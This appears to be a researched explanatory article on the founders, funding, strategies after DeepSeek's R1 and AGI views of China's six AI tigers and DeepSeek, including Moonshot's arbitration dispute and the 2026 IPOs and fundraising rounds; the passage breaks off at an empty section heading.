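# The founders and leaders of China's "six AI tigers" and DeepSeek

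## The seven companies, their founders and their backers

The "six AI tigers" is the press's name for six Chinese start-ups that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The six are Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad), Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. The hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, in 2023. It is not one of the tigers, but it became better known than any of them in January 2025, when its cheap and capable models disrupted the six companies' plans.

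Building a language model begins with pretraining, usually the most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. The developer can then sell access through an API, which lets customers pay to use the model on the developer's computers, or release open weights, which means publishing the model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. Founders often call releasing open weights "open source". All seven companies have had to decide how much pretraining they can afford and whether to sell access to the resulting model or release its weights.

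### How six companies became a group

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so many Chinese firms rushed to build a rival that the press spoke of a "Hundred-Model Battle". They had released more than 300 large models by the end of 2023, TechNode reports. Over the following year, attention and much of the money went to six start-ups that investors valued at more than $1 billion each. Liu's *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*, a Caixin Weekly cover story, put the valuations of four of them (Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and Moonshot) above 20 billion yuan, or about $2.7 billion, each.

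The grouping was already familiar by July 2024, when the journalist 于 interviewed Liang in a follow-up to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) and asked what would become of the six model start-ups other than DeepSeek. Liang guessed that two or three would survive.

DeepSeek was not on the list because membership was based on valuation. A start-up gets a valuation when it sells shares to outsiders, and DeepSeek had sold none. It also had no significant consumer product, while the other six were building both models and applications.

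### Two companies from Tsinghua

Zhipu is the oldest of the six and the most academic. Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, built AMiner, a search engine for academic papers and the people who write them, in the university's Knowledge Engineering Group. Zhang Peng, a Tsinghua computer science graduate, worked in the same group. Zhipu grew out of that work in June 2019, with the university as its incubator. Zhang became chief executive and Tang chief scientist.

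This was more than three years before ChatGPT was released. In August 2022 the Tsinghua group and Zhipu released GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model with 130 billion parameters. According to Liu, Zhipu was the first Chinese start-up to release its own pretrained language model. By the end of 2024 it had nearly 1,000 employees, more than twice as many as MiniMax or Baichuan.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, studied under Tang as an undergraduate, and Tang called him the most gifted student he had met in recent years, according to DoNews' *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”？*. Yang went on to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at Google and Meta, and contributed to Pangu, a Chinese language model. Before Moonshot, he also co-founded Recurrent AI, which sells AI software for marketing and customer service, in 2016, when he was 23.

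Yang started Moonshot in March 2023 (Liu says April). His co-founders included Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, who also came from Tsinghua according to The Next Web (2026), and Zhang Yutao, who came with him from Recurrent and became chief technology officer. The company's Chinese name refers to the Pink Floyd album *The Dark Side of the Moon*; Yang used to drum in a band. Its first product, the chatbot Kimi Chat, came out in October 2023. It could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once, which made the company well known. That was about two and a half times the capacity of the Claude model TechNode compared it with.

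### MiniMax, and the veterans

Yan Junjie came from an earlier generation of Chinese AI companies. He was an executive at SenseTime, one of four computer-vision companies the press called the "Four Little Dragons", until he left in December 2021 to found MiniMax. He too started before ChatGPT was released, but unlike Zhipu, MiniMax began with an app. Glow, which let people chat with invented characters, launched in October 2022 and passed 5 million users within four months, then ran into regulatory trouble. MiniMax obtained the necessary licences in August 2023 and released a similar app in China called Xingye. Its counterpart abroad is Talkie.

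The other three companies all date from 2023, and their leaders had spent long careers at large technology firms.

Jiang Daxin, a specialist in natural language processing, was a vice president at Microsoft before he founded StepFun in April 2023. Harry Shum (Shen Xiangyang), a former Microsoft executive vice president, backed him. Of StepFun's founders, only Jiang came straight from Microsoft, though they are sometimes described as a Microsoft team. Zhang Xiangyu, the chief scientist, co-wrote the famous ResNet paper on image recognition at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, but he joined StepFun from the vision company Megvii. Zhu Yibo, who runs its computing systems, worked at Microsoft earlier in his career and then at ByteDance and Google. TechNode notes that many people in the industry first heard of StepFun in March 2024, almost a year after it was founded. It then released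 11 models in ten months.

Wang Xiaochuan founded and ran the search engine Sogou, which Tencent bought in 2021. He set up Baichuan in March 2023 with Ru Liyun, Sogou's former chief operating officer, who had since started a company that used AI to teach children languages. They hired from Sogou, Baidu, Huawei, Microsoft, ByteDance and Tencent. Less than 100 days later, Baichuan had released two open-weight models that businesses could use commercially, Baichuan-7B and Baichuan-13B. Experience at Sogou probably helped a good deal with this speed, since running a Chinese search engine involves collecting and cleaning huge quantities of Chinese text.

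Kai-Fu Lee was by far the most famous of the founders when he started. He had held senior posts at Apple, Silicon Graphics, Microsoft and Google before becoming a venture capitalist. Liu dates the founding of his company, 01.AI, to March 2023 and TechNode dates it to July, most likely because Lee announced in March that he was assembling a team and the company made its debut under its present name in July. His co-founders included Huang Wenhao, who led pretraining, and Dai Zonghong, who had worked on AI infrastructure at Alibaba and Huawei. From early on, Lee promoted the company's low costs. He said that 01.AI had trained its Yi-Lightning model on 2,000 graphics processors in a month and a half, at about 2% of what Elon Musk's xAI had spent. This is a founder's own comparison with a competitor, so it warrants some caution.

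### Liang Wenfeng and High-Flyer

Liang had no such career behind him. He studied AI at Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, and by 2008 was convinced that it would change the world. After graduating, he lived in a cheap rented place in Chengdu and tried to apply his methods to one field after another, mostly without success until he tried finance. A friend from those years, who later founded the drone maker DJI, wanted him to join a team building flying machines in Shenzhen.

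In 2015 Liang co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund. In a 2019 speech, translated by Geopolitechs, he said a fund is quantitative if it uses computers rather than people to decide what to buy. He did not define it by the use of statistics or automated trading, since many ordinary fund managers use statistics and many quantitative funds place their trades by hand. At a fund like his, the "portfolio manager" is in effect a cluster of servers. By 2021 High-Flyer had grown to 100 billion yuan, and people in the industry considered it one of China's top four quantitative funds.

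High-Flyer's chips made DeepSeek possible. By Liang's account, the fund owned about 100 graphics processors in 2015 and about 1,000 in 2019. Its first large cluster, Firefly I, cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 graphics processors. In 2021, High-Flyer spent 1 billion yuan on Firefly II and installed about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then among the best available for training AI. The timing mattered because the United States began to cut China off from top-tier AI chips in October 2022. By one Chinese count, no more than five companies in the country had over 10,000 graphics processors in mid-2023, and High-Flyer was the only one that wasn't a technology giant.

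Liang told 于 that trading alone would have needed only a few cards, and that the hedge fund bought so many out of curiosity about what AI could do. Founders tend to remember their motives favorably, but a business partner's recollection gives his account some support. In *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, Ma (2025) quotes the Financial Times, where the partner remembered a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who talked about a 10,000-chip cluster for training his own models, and whom nobody took seriously.

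High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023 and named the new organisation DeepSeek in May. DeepSeek's independence from outside investors initially owed more to a failed search for funding than to principle. Liang said in May 2023 that he was talking to possible funders, but that venture capitalists wanted an exit and early commercial products, which did not suit a laboratory that put research first. High-Flyer paid for the work from its research budget instead. By July 2024 Liang had stopped looking. He told 于 that he had no plans to raise money in the short term, and that his problem was the American embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

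### Who paid for the others

The six tigers had no hedge fund behind them and raised large sums. Zhipu raised 2.5 billion yuan (about $350 million) in 2023 and another 3 billion by the end of 2024. Alibaba led a $600 million round for MiniMax in March 2024. Baichuan raised 5 billion yuan in its first main round. Moonshot raised more than $1 billion in February 2024, in a round also led by Alibaba, and over $300 million more that August, which brought its valuation to $3 billion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI 3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024).

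| Company | Leaders | Origin | Main backers to the end of 2024 | First product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie, Zhang Peng | June 2019, Tsinghua University | Alibaba, Ant, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaomi, Sequoia China, a state social-security fund | GLM-130B (August 2022) |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | December 2021, SenseTime | Alibaba, Tencent | Glow (October 2022) |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan, Ru Liyun | March 2023, Sogou | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi | Baichuan-7B (mid-2023) |
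| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, Zhang Yutao | March 2023, Recurrent AI | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaohongshu, Sequoia China, Gaorong | Kimi Chat (October 2023) |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | April 2023, Microsoft | Harry Shum, Tencent, a Shanghai state investment company | Step models (March 2024) |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee | March to July 2023, Lee's venture firm | Alibaba Cloud | Yi models (November 2023) |
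| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | May 2023, High-Flyer | High-Flyer | DeepSeek Coder (November 2023) |

Alibaba and Tencent have each backed five of the six tigers. Both also build their own models, so they were funding competitors. *The Thirty-Something Coup* (Zhou, 2026), a translated profile of young Chinese technologists, notes that the two companies both fund Yang and compete with him.

For the investor, this is a sensible hedge. If one start-up pulls ahead, Alibaba owns part of it, and in the meantime the start-ups are customers. Citing MiniMax's prospectus, Lin reports in *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing* that Alibaba held 12.52% of MiniMax and Tencent 2.37% after the company went public in January 2026, and that MiniMax bought $54.9 million of services from Alibaba in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax's revenue for all of 2025 was $79 million.

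The arrangement is more awkward for the start-ups, because a company whose shareholder is also its supplier and rival has less room to bargain than one that owns its chips outright, as High-Flyer did. Still, a 12.52% stake is far from control, and the six are not branches of Alibaba. Calling them "six rivals" is also slightly misleading, since several of the same investors stood to gain whichever of them won.

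### The Recurrent AI dispute

Some of Yang's investors from before Moonshot believe he owes them a share of the company. The dispute is over how Moonshot separated from Recurrent AI, and it involves two people with similar names. Zhang Yutao is Yang's co-founder at both companies. Zhang Yutong was a partner at the venture firm GSR Ventures, invested in Recurrent in 2016, and is now Moonshot's president.

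Yang says that in February 2023 he agreed with Recurrent's chief executive, Chen Qicong, that Moonshot would be a separate company and that Recurrent would receive some Moonshot shares for free. DoNews' *IPO前夜，月之暗面还埋着一颗7亿美元的雷* (2026) gives the fullest account of what he says happened next. He says he gave up half his own holding in Recurrent without payment, and helped Recurrent sell some of its Moonshot shares when the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank left it short of cash. Recurrent's board signed a resolution, and the two companies signed agreements that covered the shareholding and released him from his duty to work for Recurrent full time.

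Recurrent's share was 9.5% of Moonshot's original stock. In November 2024, nine months after Alibaba's billion-dollar round, five of Recurrent's seven investors, including GSR, took Yang and Zhang Yutao to arbitration in Hong Kong. Accounts differ on exactly who filed, and Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* also lists Recurrent as an applicant. The investors claimed that the pair had started Moonshot and raised money for it before obtaining the required consent waivers from Recurrent's investors. A lawyer for Yang and Zhang Yutao replied that the case had no basis in law or fact.

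In December Zhu Xiaohu, GSR's managing partner, argued his case on social media, as Sun (2024) reports in *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off*. Zhu wrote that Recurrent had nurtured the Moonshot project for more than two years, and that its board did not sign the spin-off resolution until January 2024, more than half a year late. He thought the resolution might be invalid because Zhang Yutong had a conflict of interest as a director, with an undisclosed holding of 9 million Moonshot shares, or 14%. GSR had dismissed her over this. Zhu was willing to drop his claims against Yang and the founding team, but he was angry with Zhang.

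Yang did not deny the shares, but said they vested over several years and paid Zhang Yutong for her work as a co-founder on strategy and fundraising. The Chinese outlet Yicai observed at the time that this explains why she might deserve the shares, but not whether she should have told GSR and Recurrent about them. Yang's answer also fits poorly with Moonshot's statement that April, after she left GSR, that she had not officially taken a position at the company. Zhu's case is also open to question, because Reuters later reported that Zhang Yutong had resigned as a Recurrent director in 2022. If she had, it is hard to see how her conflict as a director could undo a resolution that the board signed in 2024.

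The two chronologies are otherwise compatible. Yang may well have had a deal with Chen in February 2023 and a signed resolution only in January 2024. The arbitrators have to decide whether an understanding with the chief executive, which the board formalized later, was enough to let Yang launch a company and raise money in between.

Yang offered to give up some shares, but fewer than the investors wanted, and the tribunal was in place by February 2025, according to TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025). In a letter to Moonshot's investors in March 2026, Recurrent's lawyers made further accusations. They alleged that servers holding important language-model data had gone to a Moonshot subsidiary without authorisation in April 2023, and that other data had disappeared in September 2024 on Zhang Yutao's instructions. The letter included no evidence for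 these claims, and Reuters could not verify them. The lawyers also said that Recurrent and its investors were considering a separate action against Zhang Yutong in the Cayman Islands.

By October 2026 Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong and its executives were in settlement talks, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026). Recurrent and its investors want compensation equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares, worth more than $700 million at the company's June valuation of $30 billion. Because later funding heavily diluted those shares, the claim amounts to a little over 2% of the company as of June. Bloomberg reported in early October that a further round had valued Moonshot at about $50 billion, and at that valuation the claim would be worth more than $1 billion. No settlement or ruling had become public by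 early December 2026.

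## Whether to keep training frontier models after DeepSeek's rise

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of that kind. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that let anyone use them commercially, and offered the public a free chatbot. Developers paid $2.19 per million tokens of output through the API (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with $60 for o1. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

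Much of the excitement was about DeepSeek's estimate that training V3, the model underneath R1, cost $5.6 million at chip rental prices. The estimate left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of buying the chips, so nobody could have built a DeepSeek for that sum. But customers had little reason to care what the model had cost, because they could download it for free.

That was bad news for companies that depended on venture capital. Investors had backed them expecting that a good Chinese model would be scarce and that its owner could charge for it. Now DeepSeek, backed by a hedge fund, was giving one away. The tigers could still train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best capability of their time, but customers would compare whatever they sold with a free model. The Information wrote that all six were facing "a real test for survival".

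01.AI and Baichuan were the two tigers that pulled back from foundation models, the large general models on which developers build applications. Moonshot and MiniMax kept developing them, despite a February 2025 press report that they were giving them up.

### Lee and Wang pull back

Kai-Fu Lee had already settled this question for 01.AI when DeepSeek released R1. In early January 2025, 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud announced a joint laboratory for industrial uses of large models, and many of 01.AI's pretraining and infrastructure staff moved to Alibaba. Lee denied that Alibaba was buying 01.AI.

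He thought larger models were still improving, but each increase in size cost more and brought a smaller gain, and only a very large company could keep paying for it. He also considered the biggest models too slow and expensive for most customers. A start-up, he argued, would do better to train smaller, faster models and make its money from applications.

R1 pushed Lee further, and by March 2025 01.AI had stopped pretraining altogether and was selling businesses software built around DeepSeek's models. He expected the field of Chinese foundation-model developers to shrink to DeepSeek, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, leaving out all six tigers, including his own company.

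Losing researchers probably played some part in 01.AI's decision to stop training frontier models, but such losses did not force any of the tigers to stop. *MiniMax and Moonshot Intensify AI Race as IPO Pressure Mounts* (Zhang, 2025) lists Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the tigers whose senior executives had left for larger firms. Zhipu kept training models even though four executives left in the first half of 2025 alone.

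In a letter to staff on Baichuan's second anniversary in April 2025, Wang Xiaochuan admitted that the company had spread itself too thin and said it would concentrate on medicine. He did not argue that start-ups could not win at training models. China is short of good doctors, and Wang wanted to build AI doctors. A medical model has to be both capable and unusually reliable, so Baichuan kept training models, but only for medicine.

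Baichuan cut the team that sold to financial firms in March 2025 as it narrowed its focus. Co-founders Hong Tao, Jiao Ke, Chen Weipeng and Xie Jian had all left or were leaving by that summer. The company still kept to its plan, releasing new medical models in August 2025 and January 2026.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well either choice has worked. In January, Chow (2026) wrote in *China's Six AI Tigers* that Baichuan and 01.AI were both facing funding challenges. That month, Wang said Baichuan still had about 3 billion yuan and planned to start the listing process in 2027. Both may be true if Baichuan was struggling to find new investors but had not yet spent all its earlier funding.

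By late 2026 the two companies had largely dropped out of discussions of China's leading models. TMTPost's *MiniMax不是慕容复*, an opinion column from December, describes MiniMax as one of the "six little tigers" and later one of the "AI four", a label that usually leaves out Baichuan and 01.AI. It names DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot as MiniMax's rivals. Neither Baichuan nor 01.AI is still competing in the contest they both entered in 2023. Lee and Wang may still have built sound businesses, since a company can sell useful medical or office software without having one of the top general models.

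### Four who kept training

Tang Jie of Zhipu drew nearly the opposite lesson from R1. He thought the contest to build a good chatbot was more or less over and that Zhipu should train for whatever came next, so he bet on coding and reasoning. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model, released in July 2025, combined the two with the ability to act as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. Zhipu then sold programmers a cheap coding subscription.

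There was a commercial reason for this. Developers pay by the token, and a coding agent can use millions of tokens in an afternoon, while someone chatting uses a few thousand. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026) reports that China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by the spring of 2026, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024.

Yang Zhilin had to make a bigger change at Moonshot, which had spent heavily on advertising in 2024 to win users for Kimi. DeepSeek's free app then overtook Kimi with almost no advertising, which made that spending look wasteful. Moonshot cut its marketing sharply in early 2025 and turned to models that it would publish. In June it released Kimi-Dev-72B, an open-weight coding model. Zhang reports that the model scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and beat DeepSeek. Moonshot released the much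 larger Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, a month later.

Moonshot's new strategy got its best publicity from the American coding company Cursor. When Cursor launched its Composer 2 service in 2026, users discovered that the model had been built on Kimi K2.5, and one of Cursor's founders conceded that the company should have said so from the start. Moonshot had got its model into a popular American product, but a developer that releases open weights can win this kind of recognition while much of the money goes to someone else.

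Yan Junjie of MiniMax started from a better position than Tang or Yang, because he already had paying consumers. The companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo brought in money from abroad, where people are more willing to pay for AI tools. Yan kept both businesses and released open-weight language models alongside them. "If we can't avoid competition, then we have to be the best," he said in June 2025, when the company launched five products in five days, including the reasoning model MiniMax-M1. MiniMax said M1's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and being scored, cost about $530,000. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, that figure covers only one stage of the model's development.

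Running everything at once had a drawback for MiniMax. On 6 December 2026, Yan told partners that only one department had been working on language models when the company developed M3, the predecessor of its current flagship. According to his account in 凤凰网's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026), after M3 disappointed, the whole company spent five months solely on improving the model's intelligence. He said it had also rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year, including computing clusters and storage.

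Yan and Wang both concluded that their companies had been doing too many things. Wang gave up his company's general model, while Yan moved his staff onto his. Yan's company still develops video models, and its H3 model had 200 million downloads in two months.

Jiang Daxin's StepFun has attracted the least attention of the four. It trains multimodal models, which handle text, images, speech and video, and tries to get them into devices, mainly phones and cars. This spares it the expense of winning users itself, since phone makers and carmakers already have customers. In January 2026 StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan, much of it from state-backed investors, and Yin Qi became its chairman, while Jiang stayed on as chief executive. Yin co-founded the vision company Megvii and also chairs Qianli, a car-technology firm, so his appointment fits the device strategy. The risk is that device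 makers can download a free model or train their own, as Xiaomi does.

### Who pays for the training

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, a day apart, and published the first detailed accounts of what this business costs. Zhipu's 2025 revenue rose 132% from 2024 to 724 million yuan, but it lost 4.7 billion yuan, about six and a half times its revenue. Gordon attributes the growing loss to a 45% rise in research and development spending. MiniMax's adjusted loss was $250 million, a little over three times its revenue. The two companies' losses are measured differently, so the ratios are only roughly comparable.

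On these numbers, Lee was right about 2025. Customers' payments fell far short of the cost of frontier training, and shareholders covered the rest. Even Zhipu's listing raised only about HK$4.3 billion (just under 4 billion yuan), less than the company had lost the year before.

Shareholders were willing to fund the losses, however. By April 2026 Zhipu's shares had risen more than 570% from their listing price and MiniMax's more than 470%. In June Zhipu was worth $95 billion, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). At that valuation, a company can cover several years of losses like that of 2025 by selling a small stake. Moonshot, still private, was valued at $10 billion in January. Its K3 model drew heavy demand in July, and by October its reported valuation had risen about fivefold.

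This source of money can disappear quickly. MiniMax's shares peaked at HK$1,330 but had fallen to HK$87 by early December, about half the listing price. TMTPost blames much of the fall on M3. *MiniMax Shares Soar 42% as Its M4 Model Runs on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shares then rose as much as 42% in a day after MiniMax launched M4. Alibaba can absorb a failed model much more easily than a start-up that depends on the market to fund its next one. The start-up can't afford many failures, because each one makes raising money more expensive just when the company needs it.

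Revenue has been the bigger surprise. Zhipu's API revenue had already grown 30-fold by June 2025, though surely from a small base. MiniMax, which began with a chat app, now earns most of its money by selling developers access to its models. That revenue rose 703% in the first half of 2026 and overtook revenue from its consumer apps for the first time. Gordon notes that Zhipu and Alibaba both raised prices in early 2026 and kept some recent models closed, at least at first.

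In mid-2025 Zhang cited a projection by the research firm IDC that China's market for generative AI software would reach 4.89 billion yuan by 2028. By September 2026 DeepSeek alone was selling at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about 6.7 billion yuan. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek also has customers abroad and IDC may not have counted API sales in the same way. Still, anyone who decided in early 2025 that a start-up could never earn enough from a model probably greatly underestimated the market.

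None of this shows that any of them can break even, since losses can grow quickly even when sales do. The cost of staying near the frontier is also rising. Alibaba's capital spending in 2025 was 123 billion yuan, about 170 times Zhipu's revenue. The American company Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026.

Computing power can be a limit as well as money. Yan gave M4 just 50 points out of 100 on 6 December and said that limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it, according to Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. He also thought it was probably the best model in China. M4 is large, with 2.74 trillion parameters, of which it uses 66 billion for any one token. MiniMax managed to build it largely by reducing memory use.

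A language model stores information about all the earlier text as it writes, usually in the chip's fast but scarce high-bandwidth memory. MiniMax (2026) says M4 needs a quarter as much of this storage per token as the company's previous design and moves most of what remains onto ordinary solid-state drives. The system fetches each piece before the model needs it, so the slower drives don't slow the model down. This suits Chinese chips, which tend to have less fast memory. MiniMax reports that M4 on a Huawei 950DT chip produces three times the output of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's far more powerful GB300.

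That is the company's own comparison, and both the model and the chip differ. It also concerns running a finished model, not pretraining one. But part of the saving carries over to training, because during reinforcement learning a model attempts huge numbers of tasks, and each attempt requires running it. MiniMax says reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30–40% of all its research computing. Running the model more efficiently therefore allows more training on the same chips.

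M4 still trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests models on work at a computer's command line, scoring 56.6% to Kimi's 68.2%. TMTPost adds that MiniMax does not promise to surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that the gap between open and closed models has widened in recent months. The four companies that kept training have shown that a start-up can find the money to stay near the front of the Chinese field, at least while investors are enthusiastic. None has yet shown that it can fund this from its own earnings or catch the American leaders.

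### Liang takes outside money

Liang Wenfeng told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but less than two years later he was raising more money than any Chinese AI start-up had before.

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which Liang put in 20 billion himself. Sinocism (2026), in its translation of a Chinese article, lists the other investors: Tencent with 10 billion, the battery maker CATL with 5 billion, NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital with 3 billion each, and the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund with 1 billion. The round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan, according to Jiang. It is very unusual for a founder to be the largest investor in his own company's round. Liang most likely did it so that he could accept other people's money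 without giving them much say over the research.

The Chinese article calls this a break with Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". That somewhat overstates the change, since he had already looked for investors in 2023. By 2026 he could largely set the terms, and he told prospective investors that research would come before short-term commercial returns.

Within weeks, DeepSeek started a second round, seeking at least 10 billion yuan. In July, posts quoting remarks that Liang had supposedly made to investors about AI competition with the United States spread across the Chinese internet. DeepSeek then told potential backers that it was suspending the deal. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) attributes the pause partly to Liang's frustration over the posts, citing people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg had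 not verified the transcript of the remarks.

After a short pause, the funding round had resumed by late August with a target of about 50 billion yuan. DeepSeek needed the money to pay top researchers and to add about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, roughly what the largest AI data centres in the world now draw, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). It had also raised its API prices. China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that Liang told investors the increase had not driven customers away.

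The fundraising target moved to 80 billion yuan and then to about 100 billion. On 23 October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the round was complete. A month later, DeepSeek had still not announced an amount, but company registration records had begun to provide some details of the round.

*China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (Yicai Global, 20 November 2026) describes records in which the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a partnership. Tencent and CATL are again the largest contributors. The many others include China Mobile, China Telecom, Meituan, Xiaohongshu, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker Vivo. Yicai gives a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) and cites earlier reports of a final sum of about 105.5 billion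 yuan. That sum is 17.1% of the valuation, close to the registered stake.

The two rounds total more than 155 billion yuan. Liang evidently thinks that DeepSeek needs more than efficiency, although the company became known for doing more with fewer chips, and the start-ups it frightened in January 2025 had reason to think they could copy that advantage. DeepSeek has been preparing to list in Shanghai, possibly in 2027, about a year after Zhipu and MiniMax went public.

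## The founders on AGI, open models and competition with the United States

Liang told his new investors that their money would go towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Several of the other founders share the goal, but they disagree about what would count as AGI and how to build it.

### Liang's route

In May 2023 Liang told Yu that human thinking may essentially be a language process, so human-like AGI might emerge from language models. He said DeepSeek would start with text, add vision later and leave applications to others.

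By July 2024 he had more specific bets, which he named in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*: mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language. Mathematics and code appealed to him because answers can be checked, which lets a model teach itself to a high level, much as AI had with the board game Go. He said AGI might take two, five or ten years and that his staff did not agree on a roadmap. R1 supported the first bet six months later, since DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

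The fullest account of Liang's views is a leaked transcript that circulated during DeepSeek's second funding round. It purports to record almost four hours of talks with investors on 20 May 2026, but Liang has not confirmed it. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that the text was produced by speech-recognition software and tidied up by AI, so names and numbers may be wrong. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the meeting and its content. The gist is probably reliable, but the exact wording is less so.

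In the transcript, Liang describes progress towards AGI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, the long reasoning that made R1 famous, and the step for 2026 is agents. The next step is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training, which Liang considers the main missing capability. A new employee learns a job by doing it, but someone has to give an AI model all the relevant context each time. Liang thinks supplying all of it is almost impossible, and that this is why AI can't yet replace staff.

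He admitted that nobody had found a method that works. In the translation by The Low Down, he compares the research to a lucky dip that anyone at DeepSeek can reach into, and says it needs ideas more than chips. He didn't give a timeline when an investor asked for one.

Liang expects models to develop their own successors once they can learn continually. DeepSeek already wants each new model to be useful to its own researchers first, because that speeds up work on the next one. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but he thinks progress could become non-linear as AI accelerates AI research. He expects embodiment, or AI that acts in the physical world through robots, to come last. He also sees no limit yet to scaling, the improvement of models as developers make them larger and train them with more computing power.

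Liang considers multimodality less central to AGI than he did in 2024. He now calls it a component that matters for consumer products, and he doesn't see video generation as part of the main path to AGI at all. MiniMax and StepFun have bet on multimodality, so they may be better prepared than DeepSeek if intelligence turns out to depend on seeing and hearing.

### What the others mean by AGI

Tang Jie's route to AGI has much in common with Liang's. In a July 2026 letter, he set out a path through long tasks, autonomous agents and models that train themselves. His test of AGI is whether a system can produce knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity.

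Tang had explained part of his reasoning at a Beijing conference in January, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. He was confident that a new approach would emerge during 2026, perhaps from continual learning or memory, because the old one had become so expensive. Adding more data still helps, he said, but a company might now spend one or two billion on it and get little back. This is compatible with Liang's belief that scaling has no visible ceiling, since larger models may keep improving even if each improvement costs more than a start-up can pay.

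Zhang Peng has described AGI differently from Tang, his colleague at Zhipu. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he mentioned a common definition of AGI as AI that reaches the average human level across a wide range of abilities. He also described Zhipu's five levels: compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He put current models around the middle of the self-learning level.

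These standards are very different. Almost no human could pass Tang's test, and a system might pass it without being conscious. What an AGI prediction from someone at Zhipu means therefore depends heavily on which definition they are using. Zhang seems aware of this, since he says AGI is mostly a matter of time provided that people define it sensibly.

Zhang was more doubtful about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people. In September 2025, a week after OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that it could arrive by 2030, Zhang said the concept was too vague to put a date on. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reports that he expected AI to surpass people in one or several respects by 2030 but probably still fall "far short in many areas".

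Yang Zhilin's talk at the January conference was mostly technical. He wanted models to learn more from each token of training data and to handle longer texts, because an agent that works for hundreds of steps has to keep track of what it has done. He also argued that models will need more "taste", because tokens from different models, unlike electricity from different power stations, aren't interchangeable. Liang disagreed in May, saying that AI's taste and intuition were fine but that it lacked the ability to keep learning.

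Yan Junjie has talked more about who will own AGI than about how to build it. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that AGI would certainly arrive and would serve the public. He doubted that any one organisation could monopolise it, partly because open models were improving and people were starting to combine several models in one system.

Before ChatGPT, Kai-Fu Lee thought AGI was unlikely by 2041. In *AI 2041*, a 2021 book written with the novelist Chen Qiufan, he argued that AGI would probably take a dozen breakthroughs as big as deep learning, and that the field had produced only one in over sixty years. Less than two years later he was recruiting researchers to train general models. He may not have changed his mind, since a company can sell a very useful model without believing that AGI is close.

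### Why give the model away?

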